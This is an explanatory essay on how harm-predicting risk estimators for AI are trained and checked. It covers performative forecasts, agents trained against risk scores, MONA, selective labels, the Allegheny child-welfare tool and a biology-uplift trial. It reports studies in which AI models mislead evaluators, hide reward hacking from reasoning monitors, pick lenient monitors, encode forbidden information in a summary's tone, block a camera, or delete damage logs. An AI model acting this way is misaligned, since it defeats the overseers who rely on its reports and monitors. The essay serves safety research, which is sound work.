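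Some early signs in software come much closer to meeting the condition. If a command destroys the only copy of a file, the file is permanently lost, whichever command it was. A developer who wants to predict permanent data loss can therefore check for surviving copies right after the action. A week without complaints is a less reliable sign, because a command that corrupts backups causes no complaints until somebody needs the backups.

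## What each target gives an AI reason to manipulate

In the shopping experiment, a chatbot earned its reward from a judge's ratings and learned to raise them by lying about televisions. A risk estimator can be misled in the same way if a developer trains another AI to get low risk scores from it. The estimator can also learn to manipulate if its own training rewards it for changing the thing it predicts. In either case, an AI has a reason to manipulate when training or selection favours versions of it that do so, whether or not it wants anything.

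### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose an estimator forecasts the chance that attackers will break into a company's server, and the company takes more precautions when the forecast is higher. If nobody publishes a forecast, the chance is 40%. Publishing a forecast of q changes it to

40% − 0.6q

A forecast of 40% therefore cuts the chance to 16%. If the developer retrains the estimator on that result, it forecasts 16%, the company relaxes, and the chance climbs to about 30%. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 25%, the only forecast that is still correct after the company reacts to it.

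*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative if it influences what it predicts. A model is performatively stable if its forecasts are right about the outcomes that follow from acting on them, as the 25% forecast is. A stable forecast can be less useful than an inaccurate one, since the company suffers fewer break-ins with the 40% forecast. A stable forecast also isn't always the most accurate one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which repeated retraining converges on the model with the highest average error.

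Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if an estimator announces 10%, because depositors stay calm. If the estimator announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the bank fails 99% of the time. Let f be the chance of failure once the forecast q is public. The average squared error of the forecast is

f(1 − f) + (f − q)²

The second term is zero when the forecast is right. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even then, and it shrinks as the event's probability approaches 0 or 1.

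| Forecast | Chance of failure after the forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.0900 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but a developer who scores accuracy after release would prefer the forecast that ruins the bank. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Accuracy tests can't detect this kind of steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape events while their forecasts stay computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

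Training on old records doesn't reward steering, because the records stay the same whatever the estimator predicts. A developer does reward steering by training on what happens after release, or by releasing several versions and keeping the one with the best track record. In the bank example, the developer would keep the version that announced 99%, even if nobody had designed it to cause a bank run.

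An estimator with a judgment target can reduce its error by influencing annotators. Suppose half of annotators object to a joke when they see it alone, but 90% object when a score of 0.9 appears beside it. A hidden score of 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25 against individual verdicts, while a visible score of 0.9 has an error of 0.09. Influencing annotators is much easier than causing a bank run, though usually less damaging. It is also easier to prevent, because the developer can hide the score until the annotators have answered. For an outcome target, the nearest equivalent is to score only forecasts that nobody acted on, which leaves fewer records to learn from.

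### Training that ignores the effects of predictions

The Scientist AI design is meant to remove the estimator's reason to steer. In what Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariant training, the developer fixes the dataset before training starts. After that, nothing in the training objective, the updates or the choice among saved versions may favour a predictor because of the effects of releasing its answers. If the bank fails, the failure can enter a later dataset as an ordinary fact, but the developer can't use it to grade the predictor that made the forecast.

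The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, because it treats releasing an answer as an action. A forecast q is consistent with its own effects if

q = P(bank fails | do(release q), x)

Both 10% and 99% meet this condition. The scaffold, ordinary software around the predictor, must choose between them using an explicit rule that people can audit. For example, it could release the forecast with the lower predicted chance of harm. If no forecast meets the condition, the scaffold can release one that comes close.

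This rule favours honesty even where a false forecast would do more good. The scaffold would give the server's owners a forecast of 25%, although a forecast of 40% would prevent more break-ins. The owners can avoid this problem by asking instead for the chance of a break-in if they take no extra precautions, which is 40% whatever anyone publishes.

The scaffold also compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure will work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer will lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

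Removing the reward for steering doesn't prove that training will never produce a predictor that steers. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, for three reasons:

1. The harms they consider require many coordinated errors, in which the predictor repeatedly tells the guardrail that dangerous outputs are safe.
2. Among possible predictors with the same training error, only a tiny share make that particular set of errors.
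3. The training signal contains nothing that points towards those predictors.

They summarise the argument in a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous, before training starts, at any one level of training error. C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

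Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that causes severe mental harm to 100 users. Suppose this requires the guardrail to approve 100 dangerous messages to each user. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance of occurring, the chance of them all occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but this figure depends almost entirely on it. A neural network applies what it learns to many cases, so one mistaken generalisation, such as treating flattery as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors.

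A toy example in the paper shows a further limit. A marker moves left or right along a number line, and the chance of a step to the right equals whatever the predictor announces, between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy doesn't stop the predictor from steering the marker to a chosen spot. The formal version of consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike. A predictor that meets this requirement can't steer the marker to +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. It could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

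Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would show that R is too large, but failing to find them wouldn't show that R is small. Bengio and colleagues also note that the risks of many answers could add up to an unacceptable risk, even if each is acceptable alone. Like their accuracy argument, this argument doesn't cover harm caused by misleading data.

This remedy doesn't favour either target. An ordinary guard classifier also has no reason to influence annotators' labels if they label a fixed dataset without seeing its scores. But a different AI could still try to fool a disinterested estimator.

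### An AI rewarded for low risk scores

Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks and penalises it when a risk estimator gives its actions high scores. If the estimator has a judgment target, harmful behaviour can follow from four premises:

1. Training makes an action more common if it helps to finish the task and gets a low risk score.
2. The estimator gives low scores to actions that judges would approve.
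3. Judges would approve some harmful actions because they can't see the harm.
4. Some of those actions finish the task more easily than any harmless action.

If the estimator predicts human judgments of harm, training favours harmful actions that look safe. Making the estimator more accurate doesn't help, because even a perfect predictor of those judgments would rate as safe every harmful action that the human judges would approve.

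The main advantage of an outcome target here is that a perfect forecast of harm would leave the agent nothing of this kind to exploit. But real estimators make mistakes, and training tends to produce agents that exploit them. Suppose an agent can choose among 10,000 plans, and the 100 harmful ones all finish the task faster than any safe plan. An estimator that catches 99% of the harmful plans and flags no safe ones lets one harmful plan through. A plan picked at random from those that pass has about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, but an agent trained to find the fastest plan that passes will choose the harmful one every time.

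Selection can do the same without any training. If a guardrail misses a dangerous action 5% of the time and an agent submits 20 variations, the chance that at least one gets through is 64%, assuming the misses are independent.

An outcome target also gives the agent a reason to corrupt records. If the estimator learns from a damage log, the agent can make its own actions look safer in future by deleting entries. With a judgment target, the agent can tamper with whatever the judges look at, like the burglar who puts a picture in front of the camera. A developer can protect a log or a camera from the agent, but protecting the log is enough only if the log records every harm that matters.

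Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive when a monitor sometimes misses violations. In simple notation, let g be the extra task reward from breaking a rule, d the chance of detection and c the penalty. Breaking the rule pays if

g > d × c

If the gain g is 1 and the penalty c is 10, breaking the rules benefits the agent whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. Raising the penalty to 20 lowers that threshold to 5%, but it also doubles what the agent gains by avoiding detection. Baum argues that further training can therefore make an agent less safe by improving its ability to evade the monitor. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because an agent that can recognise such training may learn to follow the rules only during it.

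The trade-off also appears in experiments. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developer didn't intend. The paper found that a monitor had to contribute a larger part of the reward to suppress hacking effectively. It also warns that if the monitor's penalty dominates the reward, the model may mainly learn to evade the monitor.

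### Evidence that training teaches models to game their evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that training on people's approval made a model's wrong answers more convincing. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) found that models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate the susceptible ones. Such behaviour can be hard to detect in results averaged over all users.

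*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) compares two tasks in which agents were trained on different kinds of reward. In one, the reward measured verified work. Training increased the amount of real work, but where the rules restricted the agent's access to resources, it also sharply increased profitable violations. In the other, the reward came from reports about repairs. The reported score rose almost to its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

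An outcome target has to include every harm the developer cares about. Verified work was a real outcome, but the reward didn't depend on whether the agent had permission to use the resources. The record of outcomes also has to stay accurate when an agent gains from changing it. The repair reports were supposed to record an outcome, but they stopped matching it.

Google reported a related result in October 2026. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training put pressure on this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

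| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted open mentions of hacking would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

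An AI can also lower its risk score by choosing a lenient judge. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) let models choose who would monitor them. When the instructions required or rewarded monitoring, most models chose an AI monitor over a human one. When offered several ranks of human reviewer, some switched to the junior rank, but they rarely chose the stricter ones. One model explained that an AI would be quicker and that the problem was minor. The models may have preferred monitoring that uses fewer resources rather than been trying to avoid detection, but either motive would weaken a guardrail that lets agents pick their own judge.

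*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks, so the results above shouldn't be taken to show that newer models cheat more. Developers can apparently reduce the problem, but it is less clear how much of the improvement carries over to ordinary use, because OpenAI says that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations.

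### The case for rewarding foresight

So far, the argument about a second AI has mostly favoured an outcome target, but the MONA strategy gives a reason to prefer human judgment, at least for rewarding an agent. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later one and neither would earn the reward alone. An overseer may not recognise such a plan, especially if the agent is more capable than any person.

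Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. At each step the agent learns to maximise

reward now + expected later rewards

If disabling a camera today lets the agent collect an undeserved reward tomorrow, training reinforces disabling the camera. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with the overseer's approval:

reward now + approval now

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its results. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if each step looks useful to the overseer in advance. Disabling the camera gets no credit for raising tomorrow's reward, and an overseer who sees no good reason to disable it won't approve. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to carry out the scheme, even though it might know how.

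Farquhar and colleagues proved a version of this claim using a causal diagram. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent can therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary training on three tasks. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

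A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the separate tests.

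In a loan application task, the same kind of model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the researchers' made-up data, nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with more doubt. The monitor penalised almost nothing, but changing the stated nationality made the decisions much less accurate. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

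**Pushing boxes past a camera.** In a grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and the task ended once a camera detected a box going in. An agent trained with a long horizon blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the MONA agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, though, some horizons gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera.

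The evidence shows that MONA can work, but the tasks were small and designed to bring out the problem. The two language-model tasks had only two steps each, and in the grid world, the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. The loan experiment is also weaker evidence about monitors than it appears. When the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, the ordinary agent still hid nationality in its summaries. They think the original model already tended not to mention nationality.

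### What MONA costs

A MONA agent can't learn a good plan if the overseer doesn't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, an AI that beat a leading Go player in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would probably never have learned that move. Learning from outcomes did no harm in Go because winning is easy to define. On tasks where the measured outcome is less reliable, a surprising plan could be brilliant or a reward hack, and the overseer may not be able to tell which.

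MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. A chatbot could also flatter users in a single reply. The developer has to keep steps short enough for the overseer to judge each one, but an agent with strongly superhuman abilities might do serious damage even in a very short step. An agent may also pursue schemes for reasons that come from other parts of its training.

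Farquhar and colleagues suggest MONA for cases where a developer can't tolerate even a few disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. They didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they wrote. They advised developers to improve monitoring first, because people could still find and fix most reward hacks before the hacks did great harm.

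### When hindsight helps and when it hurts

MONA seems to conflict with the shopping experiment, in which feedback improved greatly once the judge knew how a purchase had turned out. In discussing that method, Farquhar and colleagues classify flattery as a one-step hack, which MONA can't fix but hindsight may. They worry, however, that showing outcomes to the overseer can bring back hacks that take several steps.

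They demonstrated this in the loan task. They gave the summary to a second model with fixed weights and rewarded it according to that model's loan decision, instead of asking an overseer whether it looked good. The agent still had no later rewards of its own to maximise, but it learned to express nationality through the summary's tone, and the second model used that signal to make more accurate decisions. Because the approval depended on results, it rewarded the behaviour that MONA was supposed to prevent.

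Two differences between the shopping chatbot and the loan agent explain these results. First, the shopper's later experience included the harm the developer cared about, buying an unsuitable television, whereas the accuracy of a loan decision didn't include the harm of using nationality. Second, the chatbot couldn't change the television's features by talking about them, but the loan agent wrote the summary that the second model based its decision on. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the result includes the relevant harm and the AI can't influence how anyone measures it.

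A forecast of outcomes can cause the same problem as an observed outcome if it forecasts the wrong thing. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to decide which summaries to approve. Traders might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward, without telling the overseer why. But if they were forecasting whether nationality would affect the decision, traders who noticed the hidden signal would predict the harm. A risk estimator with an outcome target can therefore supply the approval in MONA, as long as it predicts the harm itself rather than the agent's measured success.

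Such an estimator can learn from hindsight without making the agent's reward depend on what happens after each action. The developer trains it on the results of past actions, then freezes it while the agent trains. The estimator scores each action before anyone sees the consequences. This limits the agent to plans whose safety the estimator can recognise, so some of MONA's drawbacks remain. The agent can also still exploit the estimator's errors one step at a time.

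The records need protection even with this arrangement. An agent might damage a database and delete the log entry recording the damage. It gets no extra reward for the deletion at the time, but if the developer later retrains the estimator on that log, the estimator learns to rate the damaging action as harmless and approves it in the next round of training.

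## How a harm prediction can be checked

Before freezing an estimator and training an agent against it, a developer has to check whether its scores are right. If the estimator predicts human judgments, this can take an afternoon, because the developer only has to compare the scores with labels held back from training. If it predicts actual harm, someone has to record what happens after each action, which takes time and may be impossible for the worst harms.

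### Scoring against held-out labels

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any estimator can match their labels. Suppose annotators split 80% to 20% on every item. If one annotator labels each item, an estimator that always predicts the more common verdict matches the label 80% of the time, and no estimator can do better without knowing who labelled each item. If each label is the majority verdict of five annotators, the limit rises to 94%.

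A developer whose estimator scores above the limit should suspect that test items got into the training data. Close to the limit, the test can't distinguish a good estimator from a better one. Adding annotators raises the limit by making the labels more reliable, but it doesn't necessarily make them a more valid measure of harm.

### Scoring against outcomes

A common measure for forecasts of events is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it didn't. For two actions, the calculation is:

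- Forecast 0.9, harm followed: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- Forecast 0.2, no harm followed: (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04

The Brier score is the average, 0.025. A perfect score is 0, and an estimator that always answers 0.5 gets 0.25.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasting the true probability gets the best score on average. This follows from the formula for squared error in the bank-run example. If a forecast doesn't change the chance of harm, the average squared error is smallest when the forecast equals that chance. Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property, such as the absolute difference between forecast and result. For actions with a 30% chance of harm, a forecast of q differs from the result by 0.3 + 0.4q on average. This is lowest when q is 0, so a developer who used this score would prefer an estimator that gave all of these actions a 0% chance of harm.

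For rare harms, the choice between proper scores also matters. The logarithmic score is proper too, and its penalty is −log q if harm follows and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't. The table compares two forecasts for actions whose true chance of harm is one in a thousand:

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.000999 | 0.0079 |
| One in a million | 0.001000 | 0.0138 |

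If the true probability of harm is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 1 in 1,000,000 is wrong by a factor of a thousand, but its expected Brier score is only 0.1% worse than that of a correct forecast. Its expected logarithmic penalty is 75% worse, but the mistake shows up in the logarithmic score only if harm occurs during the test. In 1,000 trials there is a 37% chance of no harm, and then the overconfident forecast gets the better score.

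### Harms too rare to count

A test with no accidents doesn't show that the risk is zero. If each trial has a chance p of harm, the chance of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 1,000 clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. To show that it is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million clean trials, or 4.7 million if one of them ends in harm. The same rule applies to missed dangers. Even a classifier that caught all 52 real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test set could still miss about 6% of such actions.

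The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a developer tests ten rewordings of each of 100 tasks, n may be closer to 100 than to 1,000. Trials without failures are also weak evidence if an agent later trains against the estimator.

A developer can run fewer trials by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose only one action in a thousand touches a live database, and all serious damage comes from those actions. If 3,000 trials on live databases cause no serious damage, they show that the rate of such damage is below one in a thousand for those actions, and therefore below one in a million overall. But this assumes that other actions are harmless, and confirming that by counting would take millions of trials.

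Predicting human judgments of harm doesn't avoid the problem. If one action in a million is harmful, a developer could pay for labels on three million actions and only about three of them would be harmful. If annotators wrongly flag one harmless action in a thousand, they will flag about 3,000 harmless actions.

### Outcomes that a guardrail hides

When a guardrail blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the action would have done damage. This is the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes how a model trained on recorded outcomes estimates the chance of harm in context x among the cases that somebody allowed, rather than among all cases in that context.

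Suppose an agent proposes to delete 1,000 old folders that look alike to the estimator. An engineer who knows which projects are still active allows 800 of the deletions and blocks the rest.

| | Deletions | Would do damage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 800 | 8 | 1% |
| Blocked | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 88 | 8.8% |

Only the first row produces records, so an estimator trained on them gives every deletion a 1% risk. Testing it on further records from the same engineer would confirm the figure. If the company then lets the estimator replace the engineer, the rate of damage rises to 8.8%. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, makes the general point that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem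 in medicine, called verification bias. Doctors give a definitive test only to selected patients, which can distort estimates of how accurate a cheaper test is.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the case where a model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. If a guardrail of this kind allows a harmful type of action, the damage soon appears in the records and the mistake is easier to correct, but no record ever shows that it was wrong to block a harmless type. A judgment target doesn't have this problem, because annotators can read blocked actions as easily as allowed ones.

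The company could let through 10% of the blocked deletions, chosen at random. About 8 of those 20 would do damage. Each represents ten blocked deletions, so the estimate is 80 harmful deletions among the blocked ones and 88 in all, which matches the true total. But with so small a sample, the estimate could easily be 40 too high or too low. The company could release risky actions less often than mild ones and give each released risky action more weight to compensate, as long as every kind of action has some chance of release.

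This is acceptable for folders with backups. A hospital can also give a safe, definitive test to a random sample of patients who would not normally get it. But a child-protection agency can't ignore randomly chosen reports of abuse to see what happens. It could investigate a random sample of the families it would otherwise leave alone, though investigations can be intrusive and traumatic.

**Differences between reviewers.** *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that one reviewer may allow a case that another would block. Suppose a company assigns deletions at random to a strict engineer or a lenient one. Out of every 1,000 deletions, the strict engineer allows 600, and 3 of them do damage. The lenient engineer allows 900, and 33 do damage. From the strict engineer's records, the company can tell only that between 0.3% and 40.3% of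 deletions are harmful, depending on how many of the 400 blocked ones would have done damage. With the lenient engineer's records, it can narrow the range to 3.3% to 13.3%. Because the assignment is random, the narrower range applies to both engineers' deletions.

This method creates no new risks, but it can't show what would happen in cases that every reviewer blocks. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from the experts' decisions in those cases and from recorded outcomes in the rest. In simulations of child-welfare screening and similar decisions, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that combining labels this way outperformed the alternatives, except under the conditions where it was known to fail. Because the combined labels include expert judgments, the estimator copies any mistake that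 all the experts share.

A simulation can test some harm predictions. For example, running a blocked command on a copied machine can show what damage it would have done, without putting anyone's data at risk. People can't be copied, so a simulation of what would happen to a family or a patient depends on a model that needs its own validation.

### Checking a child-welfare tool against hospital records

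Child-welfare screening shows how developers can test a tool when they can't observe the harm itself. Since 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as past reports to the agency and family members' time in jail.

The tool's developers, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), explain in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine. They therefore trained the tool's second version to predict whether a court would order the child's removal from home within two years. This target is partly an outcome and partly a judgment, because removal is a recorded event but also a decision by officials who judge that a home is unsafe.

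The training data also had selective labels. The developers had 82,211 records, each covering a child in a report, but used only the 45,801 in which the county had investigated. The tool couldn't learn what would have happened if the county had investigated the other 44%.

Researchers compared the scores with records from the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh to find out whether the scores reflected harm to children or only what officials tend to do. One study covered 47,305 children reported to the county. Among children with the top 5% of scores, 14.5% had a hospital visit for an injury, compared with 4.9% in the bottom half. For injuries linked to abuse, the figures were 2.0% and 0.2%.

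Vaithianathan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the second version. Each odds ratio in the table is the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report divided by the odds after any other report. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Reason for hospital visit | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
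| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The developers included cancer as a check because maltreatment doesn't cause it. They found no strong link between scores and cancer across all children, and concluded that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries. But among children who were not Black, high scores were associated with cancer about as strongly as with abuse injuries, though the cancer figure is imprecise. The scores may therefore partly reflect general ill health or how often families use this hospital. They were also less informative about injuries to Black children.

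Comparing the tool's predictions with injury records did help the developers choose between proxies. The first version predicted both whether a child would be removed and whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped the re-report predictions because they added nothing to the removal predictions in that comparison, and because custody disputes with repeated calls could produce high scores.

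The hospital records are good evidence that children with high scores face more harm on average. They don't show that a score gives the correct probability of maltreatment, because much neglect never leads to a hospital visit and many injuries are accidents. They also don't show that investigating high-scoring families prevents harm.

### Criticism of the Allegheny tool

The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation, helped to audit the tool. Its paper *The Devil is in the Details* objects that the tool predicts the agency's future actions and then influences them, which creates a feedback loop. Suppose officials remove a child after 10% of investigations, whatever the score. If screeners investigate 60% of high-scoring families and 30% of low-scoring ones, officials will remove a child from 6% of the first group and 3% of the second. The high-scoring families would seem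 twice as dangerous, even if the scores were random. Training only on investigated families avoids this error, since the removal rate is 10% in both groups, but it brings back the selective labels problem.

The audit also criticises how the county presents the scores. A screener sees one result for the whole household, based largely on the highest-scoring child. If the child in the report scores 5 but a 15-year-old sibling scores 18, the family counts as high-risk. This policy labels 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. The audit also objects that the tool uses facts about the past that families can never change. Fortune (2023) reported a complaint to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care.

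The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) replies that screeners can overrule the tool and that investigators never see the score, so the score can't directly influence a decision to remove a child. It also reports that before the county had the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. But this is evidence of poor screening only if the risk ratings are right, which is the point in dispute.

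A later evaluation has the same limitation. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Two of the three researchers had helped to develop the tool. The gap between Black and white children's rates of removal within three months shrank by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. Screeners also made fewer errors for both groups, but the study defined errors by whether a removal followed, so it would count any unnecessary removals as correct predictions.

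### A randomised trial of a similar tool

An accurate tool may still fail to help anyone. A study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, cited by Liu and colleagues, suggested that the system had little or no effect on students' success. To find out whether a tool helps, researchers can run a randomised trial, like the toxicity-filter experiment. Allegheny County decided against one, mainly for practical reasons, according to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

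Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran such a trial with 4,681 children in a Colorado county. The tool was similar and also predicted removal within two years. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which reports to investigate. The team could see the tool's scores for a random half of households and worked without them, as before, for the rest. The teams always made the final decision.

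The researchers then used statewide hospital records to measure harm. These records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so the comparison avoids the problem of selective labels. The main measure combined six types of visit, including injuries, substance exposure and confirmed maltreatment.

| Measure | Effect of showing the score | Chance of a result this extreme if there were no effect |
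|---|---|---|
| Combined harm index | −0.05 standard deviations | 4.6% |
| Hospital admissions for injury | −21% | 6.8% |

This is direct but inconclusive evidence that the tool reduced harm. The injury result misses the usual 5% threshold, and the harm index only just meets it. The researchers chose the six types of visit in advance but not the method of combining them, although several other methods gave similar results.

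The trial detected no effect on removals, the event the tool is trained to predict. It was too small to detect even a fairly large change, so there may have been one. Still, a developer who measured only removals would have found no clear benefit.

The benefit also didn't come from following the scores. Teams investigated no more families overall, and no more of the families with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. A high score means a child is at risk, but another investigation may not help, especially if the agency visited the family recently. The trial therefore tested people with access to a prediction. Letting the algorithm decide alone was legally and practically infeasible. The researchers estimate that it would have done worse than people with the tool, but they based this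 on modelling, not random assignment.

### Catastrophes

Nobody can run a trial in which some groups suffer a catastrophe, and a forecast of human extinction would leave nobody to score it. A developer can still check whether an estimator's forecasts are consistent with one another. For example:

- The chance of harm within a month can't exceed the chance of the same harm within a year.
- The chance that an agent shuts down a power grid by exploiting a software flaw can't exceed the chance that it shuts down the grid by any means.
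- The chance that an event happens and the chance that it doesn't must add up to 100%.

When forecasts break a rule of probability, at least one of them is wrong, and the developer can know this before the event. Suppose an estimator gives a 60% chance to "the password leaks" and 60% to "the password doesn't leak". Whatever happens, the squared errors add up to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% is certain to reduce the total to 0.50.

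The most useful checks connect a catastrophe to events that people can test. Suppose an estimator gives an agent a 20% chance of gaining control of a grid's computers, and a 5% chance of shutting down the grid if it gains control. The chance of a shutdown must then be at least 1%. If the estimator's direct answer is 0.01%, at least one of the three numbers is badly wrong. A developer can test the 20% figure on a copy of the computers.

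Consistency doesn't show that forecasts are correct. An estimator that gives every catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance may pass all of these checks. An estimator that predicts human judgments can also pass them if those judgments are consistent but mistaken.

Developers can also test for smaller harms that resemble the catastrophe or contribute to it. Suppose a disaster can happen only if three safeguards all fail. If each safeguard goes through 300 trials without a failure, each probably fails less than 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is below one in a million, which the developer has shown with only 900 trials. But if a single flaw can defeat all three, the chance could be close to 1%. Testing the safeguards separately can't distinguish these possibilities, so the developer also needs to test them together.

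### Novices in a laboratory

Many experts worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Researchers can't let anyone attempt that, but they can measure whether AI helps with similar, harmless laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading language models. The novices spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working on tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

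Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction) forecast how many novices would complete the core tasks.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

An estimator that perfectly predicted these experts' opinions would have overestimated the success rate with language models by a factor of five. The trial is less informative about how much the models helped. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, including the 2.25-fold increase the forecasters expected.

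In on-screen tests, by contrast, novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026). Answering questions about biology may therefore be a poor proxy for doing it, at least for novices.

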